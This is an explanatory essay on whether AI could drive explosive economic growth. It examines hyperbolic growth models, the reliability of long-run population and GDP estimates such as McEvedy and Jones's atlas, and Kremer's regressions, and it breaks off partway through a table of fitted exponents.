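# Testing the growth-explosion argument: what historical data and economic models say about AI-driven acceleration

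## What the growth-explosion argument claims

The growth-explosion argument is the claim that advanced AI could raise the growth rate of the world economy about tenfold, from roughly 3% a year to 30% or more. Growth here means growth in gross world product (GWP), the inflation-adjusted value of all goods and services the world produces in a year. In its *World Economic Outlook, April 2026*, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) projected growth of 3.1% for 2026. It gave the same figure in October, compared with 3.5% for 2025, according to Khaleej Times' *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook* (2026).

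The 30% threshold comes from work for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation since renamed Coefficient Giving. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher there, had defined "transformative" AI as AI that drives GWP growth to around 20–30% a year. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson (2021) asked whether economics gives good reason to rule out such growth this century, and used "explosive growth" for anything above 30%. The world economy doubles in about 23 years at 3% growth and in under three years at 30%. No large economy has grown nearly that fast. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, put the peak rates of the East Asian economies in the twentieth century at about 12%, and those countries were catching up with richer ones.

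Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, tighten the definition by requiring that GWP in a year exceed 130% of its highest level in any earlier year. This excludes recoveries. An economy that lost half its output in a war and regained it the next year would have grown by 100% that year without producing more than it did before the war.

Most people who make the argument do not claim that an explosion is certain. Davidson calls it plausible but far from certain, and says much the same of stagnation. Erdil and Besiroglu give about even odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by 2100, and warn against putting much confidence in that number.

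### The loop between people and ideas

The argument starts from an account of how economies grew in the past. For most of history, people lived close to subsistence, so when a region produced more food, more of its children survived. The population grew, and income per person stayed about the same. Economists call this a Malthusian economy. More people also had more ideas about ploughs, breeds and crop rotations, and the better techniques raised output, which fed still more people.

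A loop like this can speed up because one person's use of an idea takes nothing away from anyone else's. If the number of workers and tools doubles while knowledge stays the same, output should double, since the new workers can do what the old ones do. If knowledge doubles as well, output quadruples. Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, works through an example over two generations. His economy starts with one unit of each input, including technology, and makes one unit of output. Over the first generation, investment raises every input from one unit to two, so output rises from one to four. The economy then has four times as much to invest, so every input gains four units instead of one, rising from two to six, and output rises from four to 36. Output grew fourfold in the first generation and ninefold in the second, although the share of income saved did not rise.

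The example assumes that technology accumulates as easily as machines do, which favors acceleration. If each advance takes more research than the last, the feedback loop weakens, and whether growth still accelerates depends on how steeply the amount of research needed rises.

The loop broke when birth rates fell as countries grew rich, a change that demographers call the demographic transition. Davidson dates the break to about 1880. From then on, rising output in the leading countries made people richer and better educated but no longer increased their number. Roodman notes that world population growth peaked later, at 2.1% a year in 1968, and had fallen by half by 2020. Income per person in the frontier economies, the countries at the leading edge of technology, has grown at about 2% a year since 1900 with no sign of speeding up. On Davidson's account, this steady growth is roughly what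 we should expect after the loop broke, because the number of researchers kept rising while new ideas became harder to find, and the two trends more or less offset each other.

AI could restore the broken link between output and labour. If AI systems could do the work that people do, in production and in research, an economy could turn extra output into extra workers by building more computers. New ideas would raise output, the extra output would fund more AI systems, and those systems would produce more ideas. Economists call an input accumulable if more output leads to more of it. Human labour stopped being accumulable with the demographic transition. AI labour would be more accumulable than human labour ever was, because factories can make chips much faster than children grow into adults. Potlogea and Ho take this to be the main lesson of the literature on explosive growth.

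The growth-explosion argument depends on AI replacing human labour across most or all of the economy, which is a much stronger condition than AI making office workers faster. Any tasks that machines cannot do may limit growth in the rest of the economy.

### The growth equation

Exponential growth has a constant percentage rate, like a savings account at fixed interest, so the doubling time never changes. In superexponential growth, the percentage rate rises, so each doubling takes less time than the one before. Estimates of gross world product (GWP) over the very long run look superexponential. In the series that Davidson uses, the growth rate first passed 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. The first tenfold rise took about 6,400 years, and the second took about 500.

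Hyperbolic growth is a particular kind of superexponential growth, in which the rate rises as a power of the economy's size:

growth rate = s·y^B

Here y is GWP, s is a constant that sets the pace of growth, and B is the scale exponent, which determines how strongly the economy's size affects its growth rate. If B = 0, the economy grows exponentially at rate s. If B = 1, doubling the economy doubles its growth rate. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2020) estimates B = 0.55 for GWP since 10,000 BCE, a value at which each doubling of the economy raises its growth rate by 46%.

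Any B above 0 has an odd consequence: the curve reaches infinity at a finite date, the explosion date. To see why, write g for the growth rate and look at its reciprocal, 1/g. At 3% growth, 1/g is 33.3. Since g varies as y^B, the growth rate itself grows at B times g a year, and a line of calculus turns this into a simple rule: 1/g falls by B every year. A number that drops by a fixed amount each year must hit zero, and when 1/g is zero, g is infinite. So:

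years to explosion = 1 / (B × current growth rate)

With growth at 3% and B at 0.55, the curve reaches infinity in 1/(0.55 × 0.03), or about 61 years. At 30% growth, the same formula gives about six years. The curve therefore crosses the 30% threshold for explosive growth around year 55, about six years before it reaches infinity.

| Years from now | Growth rate, B = 0.55 | Size of economy, B = 0.55 (today = 1) | Size of economy, B = 0 (3% for ever) |
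|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 1 | 1 |
| 30 | 6% | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| 45 | 12% | 12 | 3.9 |
| 55 | 30% | 66 | 5.1 |
| 58 | 60% | 230 | 5.6 |
| 61 | infinite | infinite | 6.2 |

The growth rate doubles whenever the remaining time halves, so little seems to happen for the first thirty years. The economy's first doubling takes 19 years, the second 13 and the third nine. Each doubling takes about two-thirds as long as the one before, so infinitely many fit into 61 years. With B = 0, growth stays at 3% and every doubling takes 23 years.

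In AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends*, the curve for the historical data implies that an economy growing at 1% a year is about 200 years from infinite size, which matches the formula's result for B = 0.5.

Roodman's full model gives a median explosion date of 2047, 28 years after his data end in 2019, rather than the 61 years the simple formula gives. For the simple formula to give 28 years, the world economy would have to start out growing at about 6.5% a year, roughly twice its actual rate. This gap is a first hint that the curve fits recent decades badly.

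Any positive value of B leads to infinity in the end, so Roodman, in a comment on an essay by Ben Garfinkel, argues that the important question is whether B exceeds 0 at all. But the size of B matters a great deal for anyone interested in this century. At 3% growth, B = 1 gives 33 years to the explosion and B = 0.1 gives 333, so growth with B = 0.1 would look exponential to everyone now alive.

Superexponential growth does not always reach infinity by a finite date. Roodman describes a 1988 model by the demographer Ronald Lee in which growth rates rise with the logarithms of population and technology rather than with a power of them, so growth can speed up forever without reaching infinity on any date. Rising growth rates alone are therefore weaker evidence for a path to infinity than rates that rise in the particular way the hyperbolic equation requires.

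### What the infinity means

The equation's prediction of infinite output may not be enough reason to reject it, even though no economy will produce an infinite quantity of anything. The economist Robert Solow once mocked models in which a quantity "will exceed any stated bound before Christmas".

Equations often give infinite answers when applied outside the conditions in which they work, because a factor that was too small to matter has become decisive. Delay is one such factor here. The hyperbolic equation treats innovation as a continuous stream that spreads around the world instantly, but real inventions arrive in discrete steps and take years to spread. Including these delays removes the infinity. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2024) makes the same point about a related model, whose continuous form diverges at a finite date while its step-by-step form does not. Even without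 the infinity, the modelled economy can still become extremely large.

Other neglected factors have a stronger effect. When Roodman added natural resources to a simulated economy and let production deplete them, the economy took off for a while and then collapsed. In *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, Johansen and Sornette put the explosion date at 2052, give or take ten years, and interpret it as the sign of an abrupt change to a new regime. They add that population growth had already peaked around 1970, so the change may have begun.

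Hyperbolic extrapolation has already been tested on population. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbolic curve to two thousand years of population estimates and announced, evidently as a joke, that the number of humans would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. That date is now weeks away. The curve had described the past well, but it failed because birth rates fell, which the equation did not allow for. When a model predicts infinity, something outside the model must change the trend before the predicted date. The growth-explosion argument depends on whether that happens before or after growth reaches 30%, which can't be inferred from the infinity alone.

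### Three hypotheses about growth

The equation describes one view of history, called continuous acceleration, in which the growth rate has risen more or less smoothly with the size of the economy, and the Agricultural and Industrial Revolutions are bumps on a single curve. If this is right, growth should already have been speeding up before the Industrial Revolution, for example between the first farms and the late Middle Ages.

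Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, contrasts the idea of a long-standing growth curve with the step-change hypothesis, which holds that growth rates rose in a few separate transitions, with no steady upward trend between them. He finds the modern rise in growth at least as consistent with a one-off transition as with a long-standing curve. Concluding from a step-change history that a future explosion is unlikely requires assuming that the steps are over. Roodman points out that the economist Robin Hanson, whose 2000 version of the step-change view is the best known, extrapolated from the past steps to a next one in which the economy doubles in days or weeks.

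Most long-range economic forecasts predict that growth will stay steady or slow down. Income per person in the leading economies has grown about 2% a year for 150 years, population growth is falling, and countries that catch up can no longer grow quickly by copying. Together these trends suggest that the world economy will grow 2.5% a year or less later this century, a forecast Roodman calls reasonable before challenging it. The data behind this forecast are far better than any from antiquity, but its theoretical basis is weaker than its familiarity suggests. Solow's standard model produces constant growth because it assumes a constant rate of technical progress. Models that try to explain technical progress usually produce constant growth only if some parameter has one exact value; otherwise growth speeds up or dies away. Davidson concludes from this that the steady growth since 1900 may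 be temporary, and he considers both a slowdown and an explosion serious possibilities.

The claim that growth is steady or slowing is about the modern economy, so it is compatible with either account of the deeper past. For example, growth could have accelerated continuously until 1880 and been steady since.

### Two separate questions

Whether growth accelerated in the past and whether AI would make it accelerate in the future are separate questions, and evidence on one only partly settles the other. Writers on this subject often merge them.

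The case for AI-driven acceleration would lose some support if the historical acceleration turned out to be an artefact of bad data, but much of it would remain, because it can start from models of the modern economy. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023) derive a dramatic rise in growth from the assumption that machines can do all the work of production, including making more machines, without using any estimate of ancient output. Erdil and Besiroglu likewise say that the basic picture would persuade them even if it were a poor account of economic history. Karnofsky, who had used the feedback loop between people and ideas in his own writing about AI, also separates the two questions. In *A note on historical economic growth*, he asks what would change if the historical pattern were wrong, though his best guess is that the data are a reasonable but ambiguous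 fit.

If growth did accelerate smoothly over ten thousand years, then growth rates are not fixed by nature, and a further rise is less implausible. But historical records of crop yields and population cannot establish that AI systems can replace human workers. The historical evidence most relevant to AI concerns the mechanism. If larger populations did produce new techniques faster, that is some precedent for expecting a larger population of artificial researchers to do the same. A curve that fits the totals, without evidence for the mechanism, gives much less reason to expect this.

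## Building a long-run series and judging how far to trust it

Nobody measured gross world product before the twentieth century. For earlier years, researchers multiply estimates of population and average income, each made by a different method. Roodman's series is a good one to examine because he documents his steps more fully than most and because the explosion date of 2047 is based on it.

### Counting the people

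For 10,000 BCE to 1400, Roodman relies on the *Atlas of World Population History*, a 1978 book by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. McEvedy was a psychiatrist who wrote historical atlases for the general reader. The book has a graph for each country or region, with a population marked every century or half-century. From 1500, Roodman uses totals from Angus Maddison, an economic historian who spent decades assembling historical national accounts. For the most recent years, he uses United Nations data.

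For populations before 10,000 BCE, he relies on the ecologist Edward Deevey, who in 1960 estimated the human population at 125,000 in 1 million BCE, one million in 300,000 BCE and 3.34 million in 25,000 BCE. Deevey calculated these figures by multiplying land area by population density. For 300,000 BCE, he assumed that people lived on 85 million square kilometres of land at a density of 0.012 people per square kilometre, which gives about one million.

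Newer figures for this period are not obviously better. Hanson (2000) dismissed Deevey's numbers as "forty year old speculations" and preferred Kenneth Weiss's 1984 estimate of half a million. But when Roodman multiplied Weiss's figures for area and density, he got 9.65 million. He wrote to Weiss, who quickly assumed that the 1984 paper contained a mistake. *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history?* (Newberry 2023) points out that McEvedy and Jones based their estimates for the years before 10,000 BCE partly on how densely gorillas live today.

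The main alternative to the atlas is HYDE, the History Database of the Global Environment, which provides evenly spaced population estimates for the whole globe. Newberry compared six population datasets and recommends HYDE, but only slightly over McEvedy and Jones, because he found the two essentially identical before the mid-twentieth century. Roodman doesn't use HYDE because it fills gaps between old estimates by interpolation, and a statistical fit would count each interpolated value as a new observation.

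He does borrow HYDE's wide error ranges of ±5% for 1900, ±25% for 1700, ±75% for 1 CE and ±100% for 10,000 BCE. The HYDE team based these partly on the spread of published figures and partly on their own judgement. They attached no probabilities to the ranges, so these are not confidence intervals, though they are the closest thing to an official estimate of how wrong the numbers might be.

### Pricing what they produced

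Maddison estimated average world income for 1 CE, 1000, 1500 and a handful of later years, in 1990 dollars adjusted for price differences between countries. There are no income data to work from before 1 CE, so Roodman sets income in 10,000 BCE and earlier at $400 a year, Maddison's figure for bare subsistence.

Between these anchor dates he assumes that the logarithm of income changed in proportion to the logarithm of population. In 500 BCE, for example, the population was about 100 million, which is 86% of the way, in logarithms, from the 4 million of 10,000 BCE to the 168 million he uses for 1 CE. He therefore places income 86% of the way from $400 to $467, also in logarithms, which gives $457 for 500 BCE without using any evidence of what people produced or consumed at the time.

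Roodman acknowledges that this rule goes wrong for the Black Death, which killed a large part of Europe's population in the fourteenth century. Historians think the survivors' incomes rose because there was more land per person. But in his series, population falls between 1300 and 1400, so income falls too, from $551 to $541.

The economist Brad DeLong (1998) used a different rule for a series that goes back to 1 million BCE. He started from the Malthusian idea that if food limits population, people who earn more should multiply faster, so population growth indicates their income. In data from the early nineteenth century to about the Second World War, he found that each extra percentage point of annual population growth went with an extra $1,165 of income per person. He then used that relationship to infer ancient incomes from estimates of ancient population growth.

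DeLong measured the relationship in the period when the Malthusian economy was breaking down, then projected it back onto the millennia when that economy still held. Roodman checked the results against estimates that Maddison published afterwards. Maddison's estimates show income per person falling from $467 in 1 CE to $453 in 1000, then rising to $566 by 1500. DeLong's method gives a large rise in the first thousand years, from $404 to $494, and hardly any in the next five hundred. One of the smaller problems is that some of the data points in his regression were themselves interpolated.

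Newberry nevertheless prefers DeLong's income estimates to Maddison's, and his reason is fair. In the version available to DeLong, Maddison assumed that income stayed constant in Asia and Africa from 1500 to 1820, grew by 0.1% a year in Latin America and eastern Europe and by 0.2% in western Europe, and was near subsistence everywhere before 1500. Researchers can't use these estimates to test whether incomes rose before 1820, because Maddison assumed the growth rates.

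DeLong also adjusted for quality, following the economist William Nordhaus's argument that official statistics miss much of the benefit of new kinds of goods. He estimated that about three-quarters of the world's spending went on things that did not exist in 1800 and so, "somewhat arbitrarily", multiplied the growth in income since 1800 by four. This adds about 0.7 percentage points to annual growth over those two centuries and none before, which makes the Industrial Revolution look steeper by comparison. Roodman leaves the adjustment out, arguing that goods also improved between 800 and 1800 and nobody can say by how much. DeLong also published an "ex-Nordhaus" series without the adjustment. AI Impacts used this series for its growth trends, but noted that it had not analysed the estimates in depth.

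The Maddison Project, a research group at the University of Groningen, has continued Maddison's work since his death and replaced many of the European figures with better ones. Roodman incorporates its revisions for western Europe. But the project does not estimate world totals, and summing its regional figures does not produce one. Newberry found that the sum rises sharply around 1250 and then declines gradually until 1700, which he attributes to gaps in the project's coverage that change over time.

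### The assembled series

Here are some of the values that Roodman arrives at. The growth rates follow from his GWP figures by simple arithmetic.

| Year | Population (millions) | Income per person (1990 dollars) | GWP (billions of 1990 dollars) | GWP growth since the row above (% a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE | 4 | 400 | 1.6 | – |
| 5000 BCE | 5 | 404 | 2.0 | 0.005 |
| 1000 BCE | 50 | 444 | 22 | 0.06 |
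| 1 CE | 168 | 467 | 78 | 0.13 |
| 1000 | 265 | 453 | 120 | 0.04 |
| 1500 | 438 | 625 | 274 | 0.17 |
| 1700 | 603 | 658 | 397 | 0.19 |
| 1820 | 1,042 | 712 | 741 | 0.52 |
| 1913 | 1,793 | 1,543 | 2,767 | 1.4 |
| 2019 | 7,620 | 9,663 | 73,640 | 3.1 |

Taken at face value, the last column shows growth accelerating, except in the millennium after 1 CE. Most of the growth before 1500 comes from population. Between 10,000 BCE and 1500, GWP grows 171-fold in this series, while population grows 110-fold and income per person rises by only a little over half. The choice between Maddison's incomes and DeLong's therefore matters less than it might seem. Before 1500, a GWP series is a population series with a small correction for income, and it can be no more reliable than the atlas that supplies most of the population figures.

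### What McEvedy and Jones did

McEvedy and Jones were open about how weak their evidence was. They wrote, "We haven't just pulled the figures out of the sky. Well, not often." They said that almost no data exist for Germany before the late Middle Ages and that there is nothing to base a calculation on for north-west Africa before the nineteenth century, but they gave figures for both places anyway. For Burma, they cited a publication based on a count of houses in 1783 and the colonial censuses that began in 1871, yet their graph goes back to 400 BCE.

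Economists have used McEvedy and Jones's population estimates less cautiously than McEvedy and Jones themselves did. The economic historian Timothy Guinnane re-examined their book after finding that many articles in leading journals, some with thousands of citations, relied on it. In *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World* (2021), he argues that the figures before 1500 are little more than guesses for most countries, and he uses patterns in the figures to infer how McEvedy and Jones arrived at them.

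One sign is how round the growth rates are. Of the 82 countries with a figure for both 1 CE and 1000, 35% have estimates that exactly double, and for 63% the percentage change is a multiple of 50. Real populations don't grow this neatly, so it looks as though McEvedy and Jones often chose a percentage first and calculated the population from it. Even for better-documented centuries, they have England adding 750,000 people in each half of the seventeenth century and Austria adding 250,000 every fifty years from 1650 to 1800.

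McEvedy and Jones also inferred population from the economy. Where they had no count, they considered what sort of farming a place had and estimated how many people it could feed. They defended their early figures for Poland by appeal to likely population densities. This method is sensible for an atlas, but it makes the figures unsuitable for the way growth economists use them. If McEvedy and Jones thought that a region's economy was advancing, they gave it more people. An economist who later uses those population figures as evidence that the economy advanced has only recovered the original opinion. Maddison added to this circularity by preferring their figures for Africa because they had assumed "a more dynamic growth process" there.

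Guinnane's third complaint is about rounding. McEvedy and Jones rounded populations below one million to the nearest 100,000, those between one and ten million to the nearest 250,000, and so on up to the nearest five million for populations above 100 million. The error therefore grows with the population, whereas economists usually hope for errors unrelated to the true values, which tend to average out in a large sample. In Guinnane's simulations, the rounding error showed a statistically significant correlation with population size between 72% and 94% of the time, depending on the year and on what he assumed about the rounded-off part. Rounding especially distorts growth rates. Portugal's listed population rises 39%, from 900,000 in 1400 to 1.25 million in 1500, but the unrounded rise could be anything from just under 20% to about 60%.

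Guinnane criticizes studies that compare countries, and the rounding matters mostly for those studies. For a world total, rounding the population in 1 CE to the nearest five million introduces an error of at most 1.5%, which is trivial next to the other uncertainties.

Copying between countries, by contrast, makes the world total less reliable. McEvedy and Jones gave Afghanistan half of Iran's population in every year before 1900, and Kenya and Uganda identical populations up to 1800. If they had guessed each country independently, some guesses would have been too high and others too low, and these errors would have partly cancelled, making the total more accurate than the country estimates. When they apply one guess about growth to many countries, the errors are all in the same direction and add up in the total.

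The data for the years before 400 BCE are even less reliable. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer published the paper that made accelerating population growth a serious topic in economics, using a series that starts in 1 million BCE. For *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel tried to trace Kremer's figures to their source. As far as he could tell, those for 10,000 to 400 BCE all go back to a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier.

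The population figures look as if they came from a rule of thumb. A US Census Bureau table of published estimates lists McEvedy and Jones's figures as 7 million in 4000 BCE, 14 million in 3000, 27 million in 2000 and 50 million in 1000. Their estimates roughly double every thousand years, through the rise of the first cities, the Bronze Age and its collapse. Nearly ten thousand of the growth curve's twelve thousand years depend on figures like these.

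### Why the sources agree

DeLong says in a reprint of his paper, Equitable Growth's *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.-Present [1998]* (2014), that another authority's population series would have done as well, because all the long-run estimates he had found were close together, apart from a dispute about 5000 BCE.

Agreement among series is good evidence if each was estimated independently, but series copied from the same source count as only one piece of evidence. Kremer took most of his figures from McEvedy and Jones, DeLong took his from Kremer, and AI Impacts took its from DeLong. Maddison drew heavily on McEvedy and Jones for the years before 1500, and HYDE also uses their figures. McEvedy and Jones's atlas relied in turn on older estimates, especially those in Josiah Russell's 1948 book on medieval Britain. Newberry concludes that few if any of the published series are independent,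 and that many fairly recent ones contain numbers between 40 and 100 years old.

McEvedy and Jones also took care to agree with their predecessors, and Guinnane points out that they themselves said this was largely why their totals are close to other estimates. Economists have cited the Census Bureau's table, which shows that closeness, as a sign that the atlas is sound.

Some estimates outside this family are also poorly documented. The French demographer Jean-Noël Biraben said he collated published figures for each country, then "drew a curve through these figures and extended it into the past". Newberry followed the references in a 1999 United Nations table that starts in 1 CE, but did not find the source of any figure before 1950. The Population Reference Bureau, a research organisation in Washington, credits its early figures to a demographer in Texas but does not describe his method.

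Despite this copying, the estimates agree less than DeLong thought. Roodman writes that published world totals rarely differ by more than 30%. In the US Census Bureau's table, the estimates for 1500 are consistent with that, ranging from 425 to 540 million, but those for 1 CE range from 170 to 400 million. McEvedy and Jones give the lowest figure for 1 CE. Biraben gives 255 million, the United Nations' 1999 table gives 300 million, and John Durand, who graded other people's estimates for reliability, gives 270 to 330 million.

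### One number in the year 1

That disagreement is about the most sensitive figure in the pre-industrial series. Three estimates from McEvedy and Jones show why. They put world population at 4 million in 10,000 BCE, 170 million in 1 CE and 425 million in 1500. The average growth rate was ln(170/4)/10,000, or about 0.037% a year, over the first span and ln(425/170)/1,499, or about 0.061%, over the second. Growth therefore sped up by more than half well before any industrial revolution, as continuous acceleration requires.

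The middle number, the population in 1 CE, ends one span and starts the next, so a higher figure raises growth before that date and lowers it afterwards if the other numbers stay the same.

| Population in 1 CE (millions) | Growth, 10,000 BCE to 1 CE (% a year) | Growth, 1 CE to 1500 (% a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 170 (McEvedy and Jones) | 0.037 | 0.061 |
| 231 | 0.041 | 0.041 |
| 255 (Biraben) | 0.042 | 0.034 |
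| 300 (United Nations, 1999) | 0.043 | 0.023 |

If the population in 1 CE was 231 million, 36% above McEvedy and Jones's figure, the growth rate is the same in both spans. With Biraben's 255 million, exactly one and a half times their figure, growth slows from 0.042% in the first span to 0.034% in the second. The 0.034% rate combines Biraben's figure for 1 CE with another source's for 1500, but using Biraben's own 460 million for 1500 still gives a slowdown, to 0.039%.

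An error of 36% is small compared with HYDE's range for 1 CE, which is ±75%. Applying that range to the 170 million estimate means growth after 1 CE could have been anywhere from just over half as fast as before to more than six times as fast. The figure for 10,000 BCE is even less certain, with published estimates from 1 to 10 million, but it affects the results less. Moving from the lowest estimate to the highest only lowers the first growth rate from 0.051% to 0.028% a year, because the error is spread over ten thousand years. With 170 million people in 1 CE, growth accelerates for any starting figure in that range.

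None of this shows that 255 or 300 million is right, and Biraben's curve-drawing deserves no more trust than the atlas. But there is a particular reason to distrust the 170 million. McEvedy and Jones knew that other authors had a higher figure for 1 CE, which would have left almost no growth in the following thousand years. In a passage that Guinnane quotes, they defended their lower figure because it lay closer to the "exponentially rising curve" that they believed everyone accepted as the best description of human numbers over time. Because they chose the figure to fit an assumed curve, it isn't independent evidence of the curve's shape.

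Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who reviewed Garfinkel's work in draft, concedes the point in his comments on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, although he favours continuous acceleration. He thinks the estimate for 1 CE could easily be off by a factor of two, enough to rule out any inference about growth rates before or after that date. He adds, correctly, that discarding the estimate isn't evidence for steady growth. It removes one piece of evidence for acceleration before 1500 and leaves readers with whatever they believed beforehand.

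### Evidence from outside the atlas

A better test would use evidence independent of McEvedy and Jones. Radiocarbon dates are one candidate. Larger populations leave behind more hearths, bones and rubbish, so if archaeologists have dated many samples from a region to 4000 BCE and few to 5000 BCE, more people may have lived there in 4000 BCE. Adding up the dates century by century gives a rough population curve for places that never had a census.

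Garfinkel examined several of these datasets, which economists had apparently not used before. The datasets tend to show bursts, in which one region's population grows quickly for a while, often at about the time archaeologists think intensive farming arrived there. If such bursts were common, average growth before 1 CE may have been as fast as growth in the fifteen centuries after it. Garfinkel thinks the better-grounded datasets are at least weak evidence against a smoothly accelerating curve.

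The radiocarbon data deserve only limited trust. Newberry notes that some kinds of deposit disappear over time, which alone would make early populations look too small and later growth too fast. The amount of debris also depends on how people live. Settled farmers who fire pots may leave far more behind than the same number of mobile hunters, so the count could jump without any population growth. Christiano expects this problem to be worst when a population is changing its way of life, which is also when the data matter most. He also suspects that researchers place the start of "intensive agriculture" wherever the curve bends upward. Garfinkel himself gives about a one in three chance that the radiocarbon data are useless for distinguishing between the two views of growth. Dates from a few well-excavated regions also can't be added up to get a world total.

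China is the most promising case, because its governments counted their subjects for many centuries. Durand graded the economist Colin Clark's population estimates from A to D, and among those for years before 1750, only some of the Chinese figures got better than a C. The historian Kent Deng has argued that McEvedy and Jones could have used the official Chinese counts to build a proper reconstruction but did not make the effort. Christiano thinks the Chinese series is the only one in Garfinkel's collection that should count as evidence by itself.

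Officials counted people in order to tax and conscript them, so people had good reason to avoid being counted. When a dynasty fell apart, so did its registers, and a drop in the count may reflect lost records as much as deaths. Garfinkel recalls that even in the 1970s, estimates of China's population at the time differed by up to 15%. He and Christiano disagreed about the same Chinese series. Christiano thinks continuous acceleration fits it well enough, given a reasonable amount of noise. The series is too noisy to settle whether growth accelerated continuously in China, let alone worldwide.

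In England the records are good enough to check the atlas directly. The historians Tony Wrigley and Roger Schofield started from the census of 1841 and worked backwards to 1541, subtracting births and adding back deaths and emigrants for each year. The births and deaths took most of the labour. Guinnane sets their growth rates for England and Wales beside those of McEvedy and Jones:

| Period | McEvedy and Jones (% a year) | Wrigley and Schofield (% a year) |
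|---|---|---|
| 1600–1650 | 0.32 | 0.50 |
| 1650–1700 | 0.26 | −0.07 |
| 1700–1750 | 0.10 | 0.26 |

The atlas shows growth slowing steadily over 150 years, but in the reconstruction growth stops after 1650 and then recovers. McEvedy and Jones got the pattern wrong for a fairly recent period in one of the best-documented countries in the world, so they probably did no better with Persia in 200 BCE.

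Wage and price records provide independent evidence of French income. Leonardo Ridolfi collected them from documents such as the building accounts of Chartres Cathedral, and his work underlies the French figures from about 1280 that Roodman uses to represent the frontier economy. In 2011 dollars, French income per person was $1,469 in 1300, $1,853 in 1400, $1,748 in 1700 and $1,867 in 1820. These figures show the rise after the Black Death that Roodman's interpolated world series misses. Income then stagnated for more than four centuries before tripling between 1820 and 1913.

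Wages are an imperfect guide to a nation's income because they cover only people who worked for hire, and because turning a day's pay into a year's income requires guessing how many days people worked. Historians can avoid that guess by adding up what farms and workshops produced, if enough accounts survive. Newberry finds that in most countries with long income series, income changed little until about 1800 and rose sharply afterwards.

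In a Malthusian economy, however, income per person would stay flat whether total output was growing steadily or accelerating. Evidence about acceleration before 1500 therefore has to come from population, where the data are worst.

### The industrial acceleration and the earlier record

The rise in growth around the Industrial Revolution holds up despite these uncertainties. One check is to set each population figure to the end of HYDE's error range that most reduces the rise. If the population was 75% lower than the series' 168 million in 1 CE, 25% higher than the estimate in 1700 and 5% lower in 1900, annual growth was 0.17% from 1 CE to 1700, more than double the central estimate, and 0.34% from 1700 to 1900. Growth still doubles, compared with a roughly sixfold rise using the central figures. Growth in income per person also rises in France and in the world totals, and estimates after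 1820 draw increasingly on real censuses and national statistics.

Garfinkel is confident that output grew much more between 1500 and 1800 than between 1200 and 1500, but he regards the exact path as unknown because the population of most countries in those centuries is still guesswork. Guinnane likewise treats 1500 as the first date with anything like reliable figures for even most of Europe.

Some evidence independent of the atlas supports a much older acceleration, at the beginning of farming. Newberry cites archaeological studies that found birth rates rose sharply after people took up agriculture, and a 2011 study of human genes that estimated farming populations grew about five times as fast as hunter-gatherers had in earlier expansions. But higher birth rates can go with higher death rates, and Newberry doubts that geneticists can yet measure world population this way.

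Between the first farms and 1500, growth may have risen slowly for eleven thousand years, or it may have fluctuated around a low average with no trend. An error of about a third in the population estimate for 1 CE is enough to change which pattern appears in the data. Roodman partly allows for this by giving the oldest observations about a third of the weight of modern ones when he fits his curve. This makes the fit less dependent on the ancient figures, but it cannot correct a number that McEvedy and Jones chose because it looked right on a curve.

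## Fitting an accelerating curve to the series

The scale exponent B measures how steeply the growth rate rises as the economy gets bigger. Taking logarithms of the growth equation turns it into a straight line:

log(growth rate) = log s + B × log y

B is the slope of the logarithm of GWP's growth rate plotted against the logarithm of GWP. Two points give a crude estimate. In Roodman's series, GWP grew by 0.13% a year in the millennium before 1 CE, when it averaged about $42 billion, and by 3.1% a year between 1913 and 2019, when it averaged about $14 trillion. The growth rate rose about 25-fold while the economy grew 340-fold, so the slope is ln 25 / ln 340, or 0.55.

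That happens to match his preferred estimate, but other pairs of points give quite different answers. Replacing the millennium before 1 CE with the one after it, when growth was 0.04% a year, gives 0.86. Using 1820–1913 as the earlier point gives 0.34. A proper estimate requires combining all the observations, deciding how much weight to give each, and calculating a margin of error.

### Kremer's regression

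Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, made the first serious attempt, using population instead of GWP. His data run from 1 million BCE to 1990 and give 37 growth rates, one for each interval between neighbouring dates. He compared each growth rate with the population at the start of the interval:

growth rate = a + b × population

If more people produce more ideas, and better technology supports more people, b should be positive and a close to zero. If technology improves at a rate independent of population, b should be zero and a positive.

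Kremer found that each extra billion people was associated with about 0.52 percentage points more annual growth, with a standard error of 0.03. The intercept, a, was indistinguishable from zero. Dropping the data from before 200 BCE hardly changed the slope. Three other published population series gave slopes between 0.50 and 0.82.

In his regression, population accounts for 92% of the variation in growth rates, but most of that variation is modern. The table compares some of the growth rates in his data with the fitted rates from the version of the regression that gives longer intervals more weight.

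| Start of interval | Population (millions) | Growth in the data (% a year) | Growth on the fitted line (% a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4000 BCE | 7 | 0.069 | 0.004 |
| 1000 BCE | 50 | 0.139 | 0.026 |
| 1 CE | 170 | 0.056 | 0.086 |
| 1500 | 425 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| 1850 | 1,200 | 0.40 | 0.61 |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 2.02 | 1.52 |

The line underestimates the growth rate for 4000 BCE by a factor of about 18, but the absolute error is less than a tenth of a percentage point. Least squares, the standard method of fitting a line, measures errors in absolute terms, so this one barely affects the fit. Kremer defended using absolute errors by arguing that ancient growth rates were certainly tiny, whatever their proportional errors. He's right, but a good fit is therefore very weak evidence about whether growth accelerated between 4000 BCE and 1500.

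The straight-line regression assumes that the exponent B is exactly 1, so Kremer also let B vary. He tried weighting the intervals by length and weighting them equally, both with and without the two decades after 1970, when birth rates were falling.

| Weighting of intervals | B with all data (standard error) | B without 1970–1990 (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| Longer intervals count for more | 1.03 (0.08) | 1.22 (0.11) |
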